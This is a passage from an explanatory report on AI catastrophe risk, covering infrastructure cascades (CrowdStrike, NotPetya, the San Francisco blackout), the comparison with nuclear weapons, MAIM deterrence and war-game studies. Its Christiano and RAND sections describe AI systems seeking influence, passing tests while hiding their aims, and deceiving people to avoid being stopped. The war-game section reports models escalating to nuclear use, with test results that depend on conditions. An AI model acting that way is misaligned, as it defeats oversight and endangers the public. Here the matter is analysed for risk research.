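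| Water | Electricity, treatment chemicals | 1 day of average use in storage (Great Lakes standards) |
| Transport | Fuel, electricity, communications | 90 days of net oil imports (International Energy Agency) |
| Health care | Electricity, water, medicines | 4 days without outside help (Joint Commission) |

Some of these backup requirements are weaker than they look. The FCC adopted its backup power rule in 2007, but it never took effect. The Joint Commission asks hospitals to plan for four days without outside help but does not require them to store enough supplies to last that long. The diesel at a nuclear plant keeps the reactor safe but does not supply electricity to customers.

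A blackout of a few hours falls within all of these limits. A week-long blackout reaches or passes every limit except the oil stocks, but most filling stations can't pump fuel without electricity. A hospital generator can run for weeks if tankers keep arriving, but the tanker company needs diesel, working phones and a way to get paid. The harm from a long blackout probably grows much faster than its length, because the backups run out within days of one another.

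### The CrowdStrike update

The security company CrowdStrike makes Falcon, software that watches computers for signs of attack. On July 19, 2024, it sent out a routine update that crashed Windows computers around the world. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch that had existed since February. The update format had 21 fields, but the software supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The company's tests and earlier updates accepted anything in the last field, so the software never looked for the missing value. The July update was the first to require something specific there. Falcon tried to read past the end of the list of 20 values, and because it runs in the core of Windows, the whole computer crashed.

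No attacker caused the crash, and the faulty file was separate from Falcon's AI models. Computers could receive the file for only 78 minutes, based on times quoted in Bizz Buzz's *CrowdStrike* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that it hit 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of the affected devices belonged to organisations that run critical services. Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024) reports that the outage disrupted a quarter of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, including every airline on the list. It also affected about three-quarters of the top health care organisations and banks.

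*CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024), by the insurer Parametrix, estimates direct losses and excludes Microsoft. It puts the average loss at $6 million for a manufacturer and $143 million for an airline, presumably because a factory can make up a lost morning more easily than an airline with crews and aircraft in the wrong cities.

Withdrawing the file prevented new crashes but did not fix the computers that had already crashed, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), more than 97% of Falcon installations were back online after five days and about 99% after ten, which is within normal weekly variation. The company has since begun sending such updates to small groups of machines first. If it had first sent the faulty file to only 1% of the machines that crashed, about 85,000 would have failed.

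### NotPetya

In June 2017, Russian military hackers released malicious software called NotPetya in Ukraine through an update to a popular tax program. It destroyed data on each computer it reached and searched the same network for others. Multinational companies had connected their Ukrainian offices to the rest of their networks, and the attack "inadvertently spread beyond its original target", according to the New York Fed's *Cyberattacks and Supply Chain Disruptions* (2021).

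The NotPetya attack disabled the computer systems of Maersk, a shipping company that carried about a fifth of the world's containers, for ten days. Staff reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in that time, which Maersk's chairman would have expected to take six months. During the outage, a ship with 10,000 to 20,000 containers reached a port every 15 minutes on average. Employees and customers processed the cargo by hand, and volumes fell by only 20%, according to iTnews' *Maersk had to reinstall all IT systems after NotPetya infection*. SecurityWeek reported that the attack still cost Maersk $250 million to $300 million.

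The usual estimate of NotPetya's total cost is $10 billion, but the Irregular Warfare Initiative could trace only $4.9 billion of that to losses companies had published, so the rest is much less certain.

Much of the harm fell on companies that the software never infected. Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2023), in *Pirates without borders*, found that losses among the victims' customers amplified the initial drop in profits fourfold. Customers with few alternative suppliers lost more, while cash reserves and bank credit helped companies get through the disruption. Companies could not rely on that credit in a wider failure that also stopped banks from working.

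### The San Francisco blackout

At 1:09 p.m. on December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation began to cut off power to parts of San Francisco. The outage peaked two hours later, when about 130,000 customers had no power. The utility, PG&E, restored power to most of them within six to eight hours and to the last 3,800 after about 63 hours (PG&E, 2025). It gave households a $200 credit and businesses about $2,500, so if all 130,000 customers were eligible, the credits cost at least $26 million. The outage grew partly because a PG&E employee shut down the whole station to protect firefighters and prevent further damage, according to *How Experience and Skill Guided 1245 Members Through the SF Mission Substation* (2026), an account by the workers' union, IBEW 1245.

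Traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But in uncertain cases a car would wait for a person at a remote centre to confirm that it could go, and the outage caused a spike in these requests, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). In a later filing with California's regulator, Waymo (2026) dated the backlog to about 5 p.m. and said it suspended the service at about 5:55.

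A backlog like this can appear suddenly. Suppose 20 people each answer one request a minute. They can keep up with 19 requests a minute, but at 25 the queue grows by five a minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the last in line will wait 15 minutes for an answer. Each waiting car also blocks traffic, which can confuse other cars and produce more requests.

Waymo counted 829 of its cars in the affected area and 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. It says the car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and that some had ordinary causes such as traffic. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six the Saturday before. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold. One stalled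 car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. The SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reports that Waymo apologised at a city hearing in March but would not disclose how many remote operators it had per car.

Another Waymo blocked the first fire crew to reach the burning substation, and firefighters had to move it. The delay was small, but a transport problem had slowed the response to a power failure.

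Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests and a way to notify its cars that an area has lost power. These changes should help in the next blackout, but they may help less after an earthquake that also takes down the mobile network. That is one reason the city wants operators to rehearse emergencies with it.

### What AI changes

None of these three failures required advanced AI, and two had nothing to do with it, but AI could make similar failures larger. Like the banks, hospitals, utilities and freight companies increasingly depend on a few AI models. They often don't know which model is underneath the products they buy, whereas CrowdStrike's customers knew they all ran Falcon. An AI failure could also be harder to notice than a computer crash, which is obvious within seconds. A model that starts giving subtly wrong advice after an update might mislead thousands of organisations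 for weeks.

Speed is a second problem. CrowdStrike took 78 minutes to withdraw its faulty update, which was too slow to prevent millions of crashes. If AI agents make purchases, reroute lorries and adjust power use in seconds, their owners may learn of a mistake only after other companies' agents have reacted to it. Requiring human approval would slow this down, but if people are needed only in emergencies, most requests will arrive at the same time. Waymo's experience suggests that a small team would struggle to handle thousands of unusual decisions at once.

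People can also lose the skills they would need if an AI system failed. There is little direct evidence of this from infrastructure, but some from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI to find growths in the bowel. Doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it afterwards. Other changes at the centres may explain part of the fall, but if the effect is real, it appeared within months and in experienced specialists.

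### Christiano's correlated automation failure

*What failure looks like* (2019), an essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes how these trends could end in disaster. The first half is about a slow loss of control, as AI gets better at pursuing goals people can measure, such as raising profit or reducing reported crime, at the expense of what they really want. The second half is about sudden failure.

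Developers train AI systems by selecting those that perform well. Some systems might come to seek influence for its own sake, and these would also perform well, because good work would earn them more responsibility. Developers would have trouble using tests to tell them from systems that simply do as intended. Both kinds would behave much the same as long as human institutions remained strong.

Meanwhile, society would hand over more work to automated systems, until it could no longer recover if many of them failed together. Christiano calls such a failure a correlated automation failure. Once one became possible, influence-seeking systems would have less reason to cooperate, because they could do better in the aftermath than under the existing rules. The failure would probably begin during a war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack. A few systems would malfunction, creating conditions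 that other systems had never encountered in training and causing them to malfunction too. Frightened people would make further mistakes.

Christiano also explains why there might be no adequate warning. If companies promptly fix every small failure, nobody sees a medium-sized one. Reducing society's dependence on the machines then looks like a very large expense to prevent something that has never happened.

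One malfunction can lead to another without any system seeking influence. Waymo's cars weren't seeking it, but the blackout put them in an unfamiliar situation, and their stops made the streets still more unfamiliar. This makes a correlated failure easier to believe in than the full story, which ends in a permanent loss of control. That much larger claim depends mostly on influence-seeking, since machines that had merely broken down would not resist people who tried to replace them.

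### Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh proposes that relatively small harms from many AI systems could gradually weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, in which emissions that seem minor individually add up to a large total. She thinks researchers have paid too much attention to sudden takeovers by one extremely capable system.

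Her argument depends on how the harms interact. Disinformation makes people distrust official advice, which makes any later emergency harder to manage. Unemployment and surveillance turn citizens against their governments, and insecure household devices give attackers more computers to use. As these problems build up, society becomes less able to correct itself, so each new disruption is more likely to make the others worse. Each harm looks survivable alone, so someone studying only one would miss this effect.

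Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a scenario set around 2040. An AI-driven cyberattack blacks out parts of three continents. Markets that were already unstable crash, and riots break out among people who no longer trust any source of information. Governments are too busy at home to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

The scenario is less useful than the argument behind it, because a simultaneous blackout on three continents would be a catastrophe even for a healthy society. It therefore doesn't show how much difference the earlier erosion made. A better example would be a shock that countries had survived before, such as a regional blackout, but could no longer withstand.

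Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption can spread worldwide, but most economies recovered within a few years, so it is poor evidence that the damage would be permanent. According to an analysis cited by Grey and Segerie, an irrecoverable collapse is possible but extremely unlikely. Kasirzadeh also allows for a weaker version of her hypothesis, which is considerably easier to defend, in which accumulated harms lead to a catastrophe that people can recover from.

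She answers the complaint that so many interactions are impossible to track by saying that regulators in each sector could watch for warning signs and share their data. She does not say where the critical thresholds lie. One practical test would be to compare recovery times over the years. If resilience is eroding, recovery from similar storms, outages and cyberattacks should take longer, even when the initial damage is no greater.

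### Why cascades usually stop

Both arguments need an explanation for why large cascades are so rare now. One reason is that systems are diverse. More than 99% of Windows machines never received CrowdStrike's bad file, and companies that used other security software could carry on. Many systems also have a local fallback, such as a hospital generator or a valve that staff can turn by hand. People also improvise when systems fail. Maersk had no rehearsed way to run global shipping without computers, but its staff and customers worked one out within days.

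A strong objection to predictions that one failure will bring down everything is that people will try to stop it from spreading, and they can try things that no plan or model included. Simple models of spreading failure usually leave this out, so they may well exaggerate the danger.

The objection is weaker as a forecast. Maersk's staff could move containers by hand because they knew the business and because its customers still had working phones and computers. A company that had replaced most of those employees with AI agents would have fewer people to improvise. Diversity can also shrink without anyone intending it, if thousands of companies each choose the cheapest good model. And if Christiano is right about missing warnings, the risk of a failure that nobody can contain could be growing despite a long record of contained ones. Still, the record so far is evidence for the optimists' view.

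### Recovery

The length of an outage depends on how much is broken and how fast people can repair it. In San Francisco, PG&E sent every available engineer and electrician to one damaged substation, and the job took 63 hours. If 30 substations had suffered similar damage and the same crews had repaired them one after another, the last would have come back after about 11 weeks. Crews from other regions could have shortened that, but only if those regions could spare them.

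Some repairs also have to wait for parts. The research firm Wood Mackenzie put the delivery time for large transformers at 80 to 210 weeks in 2024. A utility with a compatible spare could finish the repair in a small fraction of that time, so spares are very valuable even though most will sit unused for decades.

Organizations also need backups of their data. Columbia SIPA (2022), in a case study of Maersk, stresses dividing networks and having a solid plan for recovering data. Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* (2018) that NotPetya wiped all but one of Maersk's roughly 150 copies of the directory that controlled access to its network. The surviving copy was in Ghana, where a power cut had happened to disconnect it before the attack. Deliberately keeping a copy offline would have given Maersk the same protection without relying on chance.

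Restarting also takes practice, because the usual means of coordination may have failed. CSIS warns that an attack on several sectors would probably degrade digital communications, and that CISA, which would coordinate the American response, lacks clear authority to direct other agencies. CSIS recommends a physical operations centre and regular exercises with the companies that own most of the infrastructure. These exercises are most useful when participants have to work without things they usually rely on, such as mobile phones, card payments and the AI system that writes the repair schedule.

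A disaster becomes a lasting collapse when it destroys the means of repair faster than people can restore them. After a regional disaster such as a hurricane, help can come from outside. A fault in AI systems used worldwide could leave far fewer outsiders able to help. Even then, recovery would not require rebuilding everything as it was. Survivors would first need clean water, food and some electricity, and they would have a much better chance of restoring these where they still had machines that ran without the failed systems and people who could operate them.

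## How AI compares with nuclear weapons as a picture of catastrophe

Nuclear war is the standard example of a disaster that could destroy the means of recovery in many countries at once, and people who warn about AI often compare the two. They use the comparison to argue that AI could do as much harm, that the danger is urgent, that countries are in a race, or that governments could control AI as they control uranium. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others.

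### What people use the comparison to prove

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed it. The statement addressed only the scale and urgency of the risk, so signatories did not have to agree on how AI might kill people. Elon Musk went further and called AI a "significantly higher risk" than nuclear weapons, according to *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024).

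Others look to nuclear regulation as a model for controlling AI. UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has also cited the IAEA as an example, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has suggested an equivalent of the American agency that regulates nuclear power stations.

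When politicians and commentators compare AI with nuclear weapons, they more often have a race in mind. Americans called it a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a surprisingly good model. This use of the comparison can undermine the others, because a government that believes it is in a race has less reason to accept inspectors.

### Deaths in a nuclear war

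Nine states had about 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, according to an annual count by SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute (*Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks*, 2026). About 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use, and between 2,100 and 2,200 of those were on missiles at high alert.

The bombs the United States dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 killed an estimated 110,000 to 210,000 people by the end of that year. All figures for a larger war come from models. In *Nature Food*, Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022) estimated that a war between India and Pakistan with 100 weapons roughly the size of the Hiroshima bomb would directly kill 27 million people, and that a war between the United States and Russia with 4,400 larger weapons would directly kill 360 million.

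Famine could kill many more people than the explosions. Burning cities would send soot into the upper atmosphere, above the rain that would otherwise wash it out, and the soot would block sunlight for years, causing a nuclear winter. Xia and colleagues estimated that two years after the smaller war, 255 million people would have no food, about 9 times as many as the explosions killed. Two years after the larger war, more than 5 billion would have none, about 15 times as many as the explosions killed.

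The famine figures are much less certain than the direct deaths, because they depend on how much fuel a city contains and how high the smoke rises. Reisner and colleagues (2018), at Los Alamos National Laboratory, simulated a similar war between India and Pakistan and found that far less soot would reach the upper atmosphere. Critics replied that the simulation assumed too little fuel. Susan Solomon, who co-authored a 2025 US National Academies report on the subject, also came to see smoke and fuel as crucial, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). The National Academies report left out the effects of fallout. Xia and colleagues assumed that countries would stop trading food, so the toll could be lower than they estimated if governments had prepared to share it.

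The estimated death tolls for the AI pathways in the earlier sections are far lower. The highest estimate of infant deaths in Africa after the 2008 financial crisis is 50,000, less than one five-hundredth of the direct deaths in the smaller nuclear war, and the estimates for a week-long blackout are lower than that. The only claim of deaths on a nuclear scale is about a year-long blackout across the United States, and there is little evidence for it. These estimates are not upper limits, but an argument that AI could do as much harm as nuclear war has to rest on a different pathway, such as an engineered pandemic, or on AI systems with much more control over the world than today's have.

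### Nuclear weapons and AI side by side

The table compares nuclear weapons with the four routes to AI catastrophe described in the earlier sections. The AI column lists the routes separately where they differ.

| | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|
| How harm is produced | Blast, heat, radiation, then famine | Grid: loss of power. Finance: forced sales, runs and failed payments. Robots: collisions or explosives. Cyberattack: disabled or misused computers |
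| Speed | Minutes for the explosions, years for the famine | Grid: seconds to fail, days to become catastrophic. Finance: minutes to days. Robots: minutes to hours. Cyberattack: hours to get in, sometimes months in hiding |
| Who can cause it | Nine states | Grid: probably a few states. Finance: large firms, or many small traders together. Robots: armies, makers or a fleet's hijacker. Cyberattack: states, gangs and misdirected AI agents |
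| Whether it can be copied | Designs can, but uranium and plutonium cannot | Software can, within minutes. Robots and drones need factories |
| Whether intent is needed | Usually, though a false alarm could start a war | Grid: probably, for a long blackout. Finance: no. Robots: no for a stalled fleet, usually for mass killing. Cyberattack: no, as stray agents have shown |
| Attribution | Fast for a missile, slower for a smuggled bomb | Grid and cyberattack: weeks, or never. Finance: hard when many firms act alike. Robots: the maker is easy to identify, a hijacker is not |
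| Visibility to inspectors | Good for reactors and enrichment plants, poor for stored warheads | Large data centres are visible, but copies of a model are not. Finance: regulators can demand trading records. Robots: easy to count |
| Peaceful uses | Electricity and medicine | Most uses in all four areas, often with the same models |
| Past record | Two cities destroyed in 1945 | No known catastrophe on any of the four routes |

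The most important difference between nuclear weapons and AI may be how they cause harm. A warhead carries its own destructive energy, and very little can stop a missile in flight. An AI system has to work through other equipment, which gives people more chances to stop the harm. But far more people can set off harm through AI, and it can also start by accident. Even if each attempt is unlikely to succeed, millions of attempts make it more likely that one will.

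### Nuclear war or nuclear winter

Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack accept that AI is dangerous but argue in *Today’s AI Threat* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024) that it is more like nuclear winter than nuclear war. They write that comparing AI with the immediate effects of a nuclear strike revives all-or-nothing thinking from the early Cold War that drove some of the most dangerous parts of the arms race. They would rather treat AI as a disruption whose effects spread unpredictably through global systems. They think this disruption has already begun, with disinformation that makes people distrust one another and social media algorithms that divide them.

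Much of what could happen to infrastructure resembles nuclear winter. Most of the harm from a long blackout would come later and indirectly, as did much of the harm from NotPetya. The comparison doesn't make AI sound milder, since famine accounts for more of the estimated deaths from a nuclear war than the explosions do.

The nuclear comparison fits gradual social harm less well. Nuclear winter has an obvious trigger, and scientists can test parts of the theory by measuring smoke from large fires. Nobody has a comparable way to measure how much distrust a society can absorb before it stops working. Kasirzadeh's argument about accumulating harms also lacks such a measure. Zimmer and Rodehau-Noack's version is therefore a better description of how AI harm might spread, but it gives little help in estimating how bad the harm would be.

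### Why uranium is easier to control than software

The case against copying nuclear controls is stronger, and Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn make it in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They describe the non-proliferation system as a kind of export cartel, in which countries that control nuclear materials share them for energy and withhold them from anyone who wants a bomb. A cartel works only if outsiders can't get the goods elsewhere. Bomb-makers need enriched uranium or plutonium, but Horowitz and Kahn see no equivalent for AI. Advanced chips come closest because a few companies dominate their production, but smugglers have taken large numbers to China, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs.

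Horowitz and Kahn also point to a difference in strategic value. Even one crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's strategic position, so it makes sense to focus on stopping countries from getting their first. AI becomes more useful by degrees, with no similar threshold to stop countries from crossing. Horowitz and Kahn accept that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might create such a threshold, but they consider the concept ambiguous and unproven.

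Klyman and Piliero add that nuclear technology has a fairly clear line between peaceful and military use. A power station can run without bomb-grade uranium, so inspectors know what to look for. An AI model that helps chemists design medicines might also help someone make a poison, and an inspector couldn't remove one ability and be sure the other would remain. Private companies also lead AI development, having built 51 notable machine learning models in 2023, compared with two built by governments.

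Horowitz and Kahn would rather strengthen existing bodies, such as medicine and aviation regulators. This approach suits most of the barriers in the earlier sections. A grid regulator can require manual controls, and a financial regulator can limit borrowing, without deciding who may own an AI model. But a sector regulator can do little about a general-purpose hacking agent that threatens every sector, or about a model that its own developer can't control.

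An AI agency that exactly copied the IAEA would also monitor every country except those with the most powerful systems. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) explains that the IAEA inspects civilian sites to make sure that states without nuclear weapons do not divert material to make them. It does not disarm the states that already have them. The nuclear model is itself weakening. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026, and in May a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed outcome for the third time in a row, as SIPRI reports.

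### The case for keeping the comparison

These objections are mostly about stopping the spread of a technology, which was only part of nuclear policy. During the Cold War the United States shared with the Soviet Union a kind of electronic lock that prevents anyone from arming a warhead without a code. It helped its rival because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. Klyman and Piliero suggest that the United States and China could share AI safety technology in the same way. They also point to a 1972 agreement that limited dangerous manoeuvres between American and Soviet ships. Because it restricted manoeuvres rather than the ships themselves, it stayed useful as the technology changed. A similar agreement could require countries to tell one another about dangerous AI incidents.

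Governments could also agree not to attack certain targets, such as hospitals and water systems. This would not require counting anyone's AI chips, but investigators would still have to identify anyone who broke the agreement. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, a briefing paper from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs (FIIA), describes this broader reading of nuclear history as useful, including as a warning that unchecked competition will speed the spread of unsafe systems.

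Partial control could also be worthwhile. Horowitz and Kahn accept that export controls can delay competitors from catching up. A delay may be a poor result for a policy meant to keep a weapon from ever spreading, but delaying attackers can be enough for a waterworks that needs two more years to replace its controllers, if it uses the time to do so.

The comparison is therefore useful for finding ways to manage a rivalry, but much less useful as a plan for keeping AI in a few hands. Even for managing a rivalry, the two cases differ in an important way, because nuclear rivals had seen what the weapons did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki before they negotiated. Governments would have to either agree on AI without a similar demonstration or wait for one.

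### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) borrows from nuclear strategy to propose mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. Under MAIM, a state that tried to gain permanent dominance through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and covert interference, move on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centres. If every state expected this, none would have much reason to try.

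Some present conditions support the proposal. Large data centres are hard to hide, and they depend on power and cooling that an attacker could disrupt. States already spy on one another's technology companies. The proposal would not require a treaty, which makes it attractive when few governments trust each other.

Critics, including Jason Ross Arnold (2025) in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, doubt that states could tell when to act. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the American military academy, explains that an AI breakthrough would not leave physical traces like those of a nuclear test. After the Soviet Union secretly tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, British and American aircraft collected radioactive particles on paper filters, and even then some officials did not want to believe the result.

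Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival is close to a decisive breakthrough, and that intelligence analysts would raise the alarm in 90% of cases where it was close and 10% where it wasn't. The probability of a true alarm is then 4.5% (0.05 × 0.9), and of a false alarm 9.5% (0.95 × 0.1). About two-thirds of alarms would be false, and each false alarm might lead to an attack on a nuclear-armed country. Better intelligence would help, but a government that feared permanent defeat might act on weaker evidence.

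MAIM also requires sabotage that stops the project, whereas nuclear retaliation deters even if nobody ever carries it out. A developer with copies of its model in several places could resume work within weeks afterwards. An attack that suddenly disconnected very large data centres could also disturb the grid far more than the 2024 incident in Virginia did, and perhaps start the kind of blackout the policy is supposed to help prevent.

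### AI models in simulated nuclear crises

AI could also make nuclear war more likely. In the best-known experiment on this, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the Cold War. They played 21 games across seven scenarios, including a dispute over minerals and a threat to overthrow the government.

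Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do, and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to full-scale nuclear war. The game revealed both sides' actions at the same time. Occasionally it simulated an accident by making a nuclear-level action one to three steps more severe than the model had chosen.

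Headlines reported that the models went nuclear in 95% of games, but that figure has been used to mean two things. In 20 of 21 games (95%), both sides at least signalled that they might use nuclear weapons. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses the figure this way in its headline, but on the same page Payne gives 95% as the share of games with "tactical nuclear use", meaning strikes with battlefield nuclear weapons.

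The second count may be too high. It includes every action at or above a limited nuclear strike on Payne's scale, but two of those actions, a threat against cities and a final warning, are only threats. A model could therefore be counted as using nuclear weapons when it had only threatened to.

Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* gives about 75% for tactical nuclear use, although at least one side reached that level in 20 of 21 games. The 75% may count sides instead of games, which would make the two figures compatible. Each model played 14 sides, and Claude reached tactical use in 12 of them, Gemini in 11 and GPT-5.2 in 9, for a total of 32 of 42 sides, or 76%.

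Full-scale nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because simulated accidents made its chosen actions more severe. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when losing badly. Nuclear-level actions made the opponent back down only 25% of the time.

The rules explain part of this. The side that escalated more gained territory, and a side with enough territory won the game. An all-out nuclear attack counted as mutual destruction only if both sides launched one in the same turn, so a model could win by destroying its opponent first. In one scenario, the players were told that whoever struck first would probably survive. No people played under the same rules, so the results can't show whether the models were more reckless than human players would have been. The results are better evidence that models will use nuclear weapons when a game rewards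 it than that they are generally inclined to use them.

The effect of deadlines is more worrying. In games without one, GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use only 17% of the time and lost every match against another model. With a deadline, it reached that level every time and won 75% of its games. The scenarios differed in other ways too, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. But a safety test that included only the open-ended games would have made GPT-5.2 look far more cautious than it was in the games with deadlines.

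RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes follow-up simulations that Leo Keay ran with more realistic scenarios, including a war over Taiwan in 2030. He asked the model to weigh escalation against restraint and repeated the process hundreds of times. Sides tended to use nuclear weapons when they were about to lose a regional war, well before their survival was at stake, and that use usually remained limited. These results are less alarming than Payne's headline figure, but they are not reassuring, because states lose regional wars much more often than they face destruction.

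### How AI could make nuclear war more likely

Peter Singer, a military technology analyst, thinks such experiments test the wrong danger. In AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), he argues that no leader would hand the most important decision of their life to a machine or follow its advice against their own judgement. American law calls for a human in the loop, and in 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that AI should never have the authority to launch. Armies also have little need for AI in this role, because most nuclear targets are large and chosen in advance. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's military found none about nuclear decisions.

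Singer is probably right about the deliberate transfer of launch authority in the United States and China, but his argument is weaker for other countries. Russia reportedly still has Perimeter, a partly automatic Soviet system for retaliating if an attack cuts off its leaders. North Korea said in 2022 that it would launch automatically if an attack endangered its command system. The Modern War Institute essay, which describes both, also says that "human in the loop" has no agreed meaning. For example, a president may make the final decision personally but rely on software that has mistaken other objects for missiles.

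Singer's own concerns are arms races, mistakes and speed. Governments that believe AI will decide the next war may race to develop it and feel less secure as their rivals do the same. Judging how well another military's AI works is harder than counting its ships and warheads, so governments may overestimate a threat or their own strength. AI-generated images have already fooled leaders of nuclear powers. Horowitz and Kahn's point that AI becomes useful by degrees is in tension with Singer's view of the race, but leaders may still race if they wrongly believe there can be only one winner.

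Singer warns that manoeuvring hypersonic missiles, which use AI-enabled guidance, could cut decision time from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. This seems to be the weakest part of his case, because the shorter warning comes mainly from the missiles' low flight path, which hides them from ground radar for longer. A country with infrared satellites could also still see the launch, so the danger is greater for countries without them.

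AI could also threaten the weapons that make deterrence work. A country can retaliate after a surprise attack because its submarines and mobile missiles are hard to find. If AI could pick them out from faint traces in sensor data, their owner might fear losing them and feel pressure to fire first. RAND's *Will Artificial Intelligence Undermine Nuclear Stability?* (2018) warned that AI could make nuclear war more likely without ever controlling a weapon. But the same technology can help the side that is hiding, for example by running underwater drones that imitate a submarine. According to the Modern War Institute essay, an advantage in this contest is likely to be short-lived and hard to measure. That offers some protection against a confident first strike, but it could also encourage both sides to build more weapons.

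Cyberattacks may be the closest link between nuclear risk and the rest of the evidence on AI. Some satellites and communication systems serve both conventional and nuclear forces. An AI agent sent to disrupt ordinary military communications could enter one of these shared systems by mistake, and the victim might take the intrusion as preparation for a nuclear attack. This could happen even if the agent had no authority over nuclear weapons, and its operators might not know which system it had entered until the crisis had begun.

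### RAND's study of extinction

In 2025, RAND, an American research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. In it, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat to humanity. They then tried to disprove it with scenarios based on nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate changes to the climate.

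They judged nuclear war unlikely to kill everyone, even if an AI system set off the world's whole arsenal. People live in too many places for the explosions to reach them all, and there aren't enough warheads to contaminate all farmland. The fires would also produce less soot than the asteroid impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs. The famine estimates by Xia and colleagues support this judgment, since even their worst case leaves about a billion people alive. Brian Toon and Alan Robock, two leading researchers on nuclear winter, are more pessimistic. Their 2025 book *Earth in Flames* compares the dinosaurs' fate with possible human extinction after a nuclear war.

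The RAND team considered pandemics a bigger threat than nuclear war, according to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*. The team's climate scenario came closest to disproving the hypothesis. Manufacturing enormous quantities of extremely powerful greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable, which the team called "a true extinction threat," as quoted by The Sociable. But the team could not say how AI would be essential to this, and an AI system would have to hide such a large industrial project from people for a long time.

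In the team's view, an AI system could cause extinction only if it had that goal, gained access to important physical systems, deceived or persuaded people so that they didn't stop it, and kept running after the people who maintained it were gone. The last requirement is especially hard to meet while AI systems still depend on human workers.

The study's conclusion is only about extinction, so it offers little comfort about lesser disasters. A nuclear war that killed five billion people would not count. The team also examined the three methods separately, though they acknowledged that a capable adversary might well combine them. A disease that spread during a nuclear winter would reach people who were already starving and had few working hospitals, and it could kill many who would have survived either disaster alone.

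## How experts rank the risks

None of the routes described so far has led to an AI catastrophe, so nobody can calculate the probability of one from past cases. Researchers instead ask experts and forecasters for estimates. The estimates for the period up to 2030 range from 0.01% to more than 21%, largely because the questions were about very different kinds of catastrophe.

### A survey of 272 experts

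In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see the group's answers and then answer again. The experts gave their first ratings in September 2025 and could explain them. In October and November they saw the others' ratings and explanations, and could revise their own ratings. Anonymity makes people less likely to defer to famous colleagues, and the explanations help clear up misunderstandings. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

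Participants needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research or policy on AI risk. They rated 24 risks from an earlier review, which had sorted 1,725 risks from 74 lists into seven groups.

| Group | Risks |
|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; security flaws in AI systems |
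| Misinformation | False information; loss of a shared reality |
| Malicious use | Disinformation and surveillance; weapons and cyberattacks; fraud and scams |
| Human–computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency |
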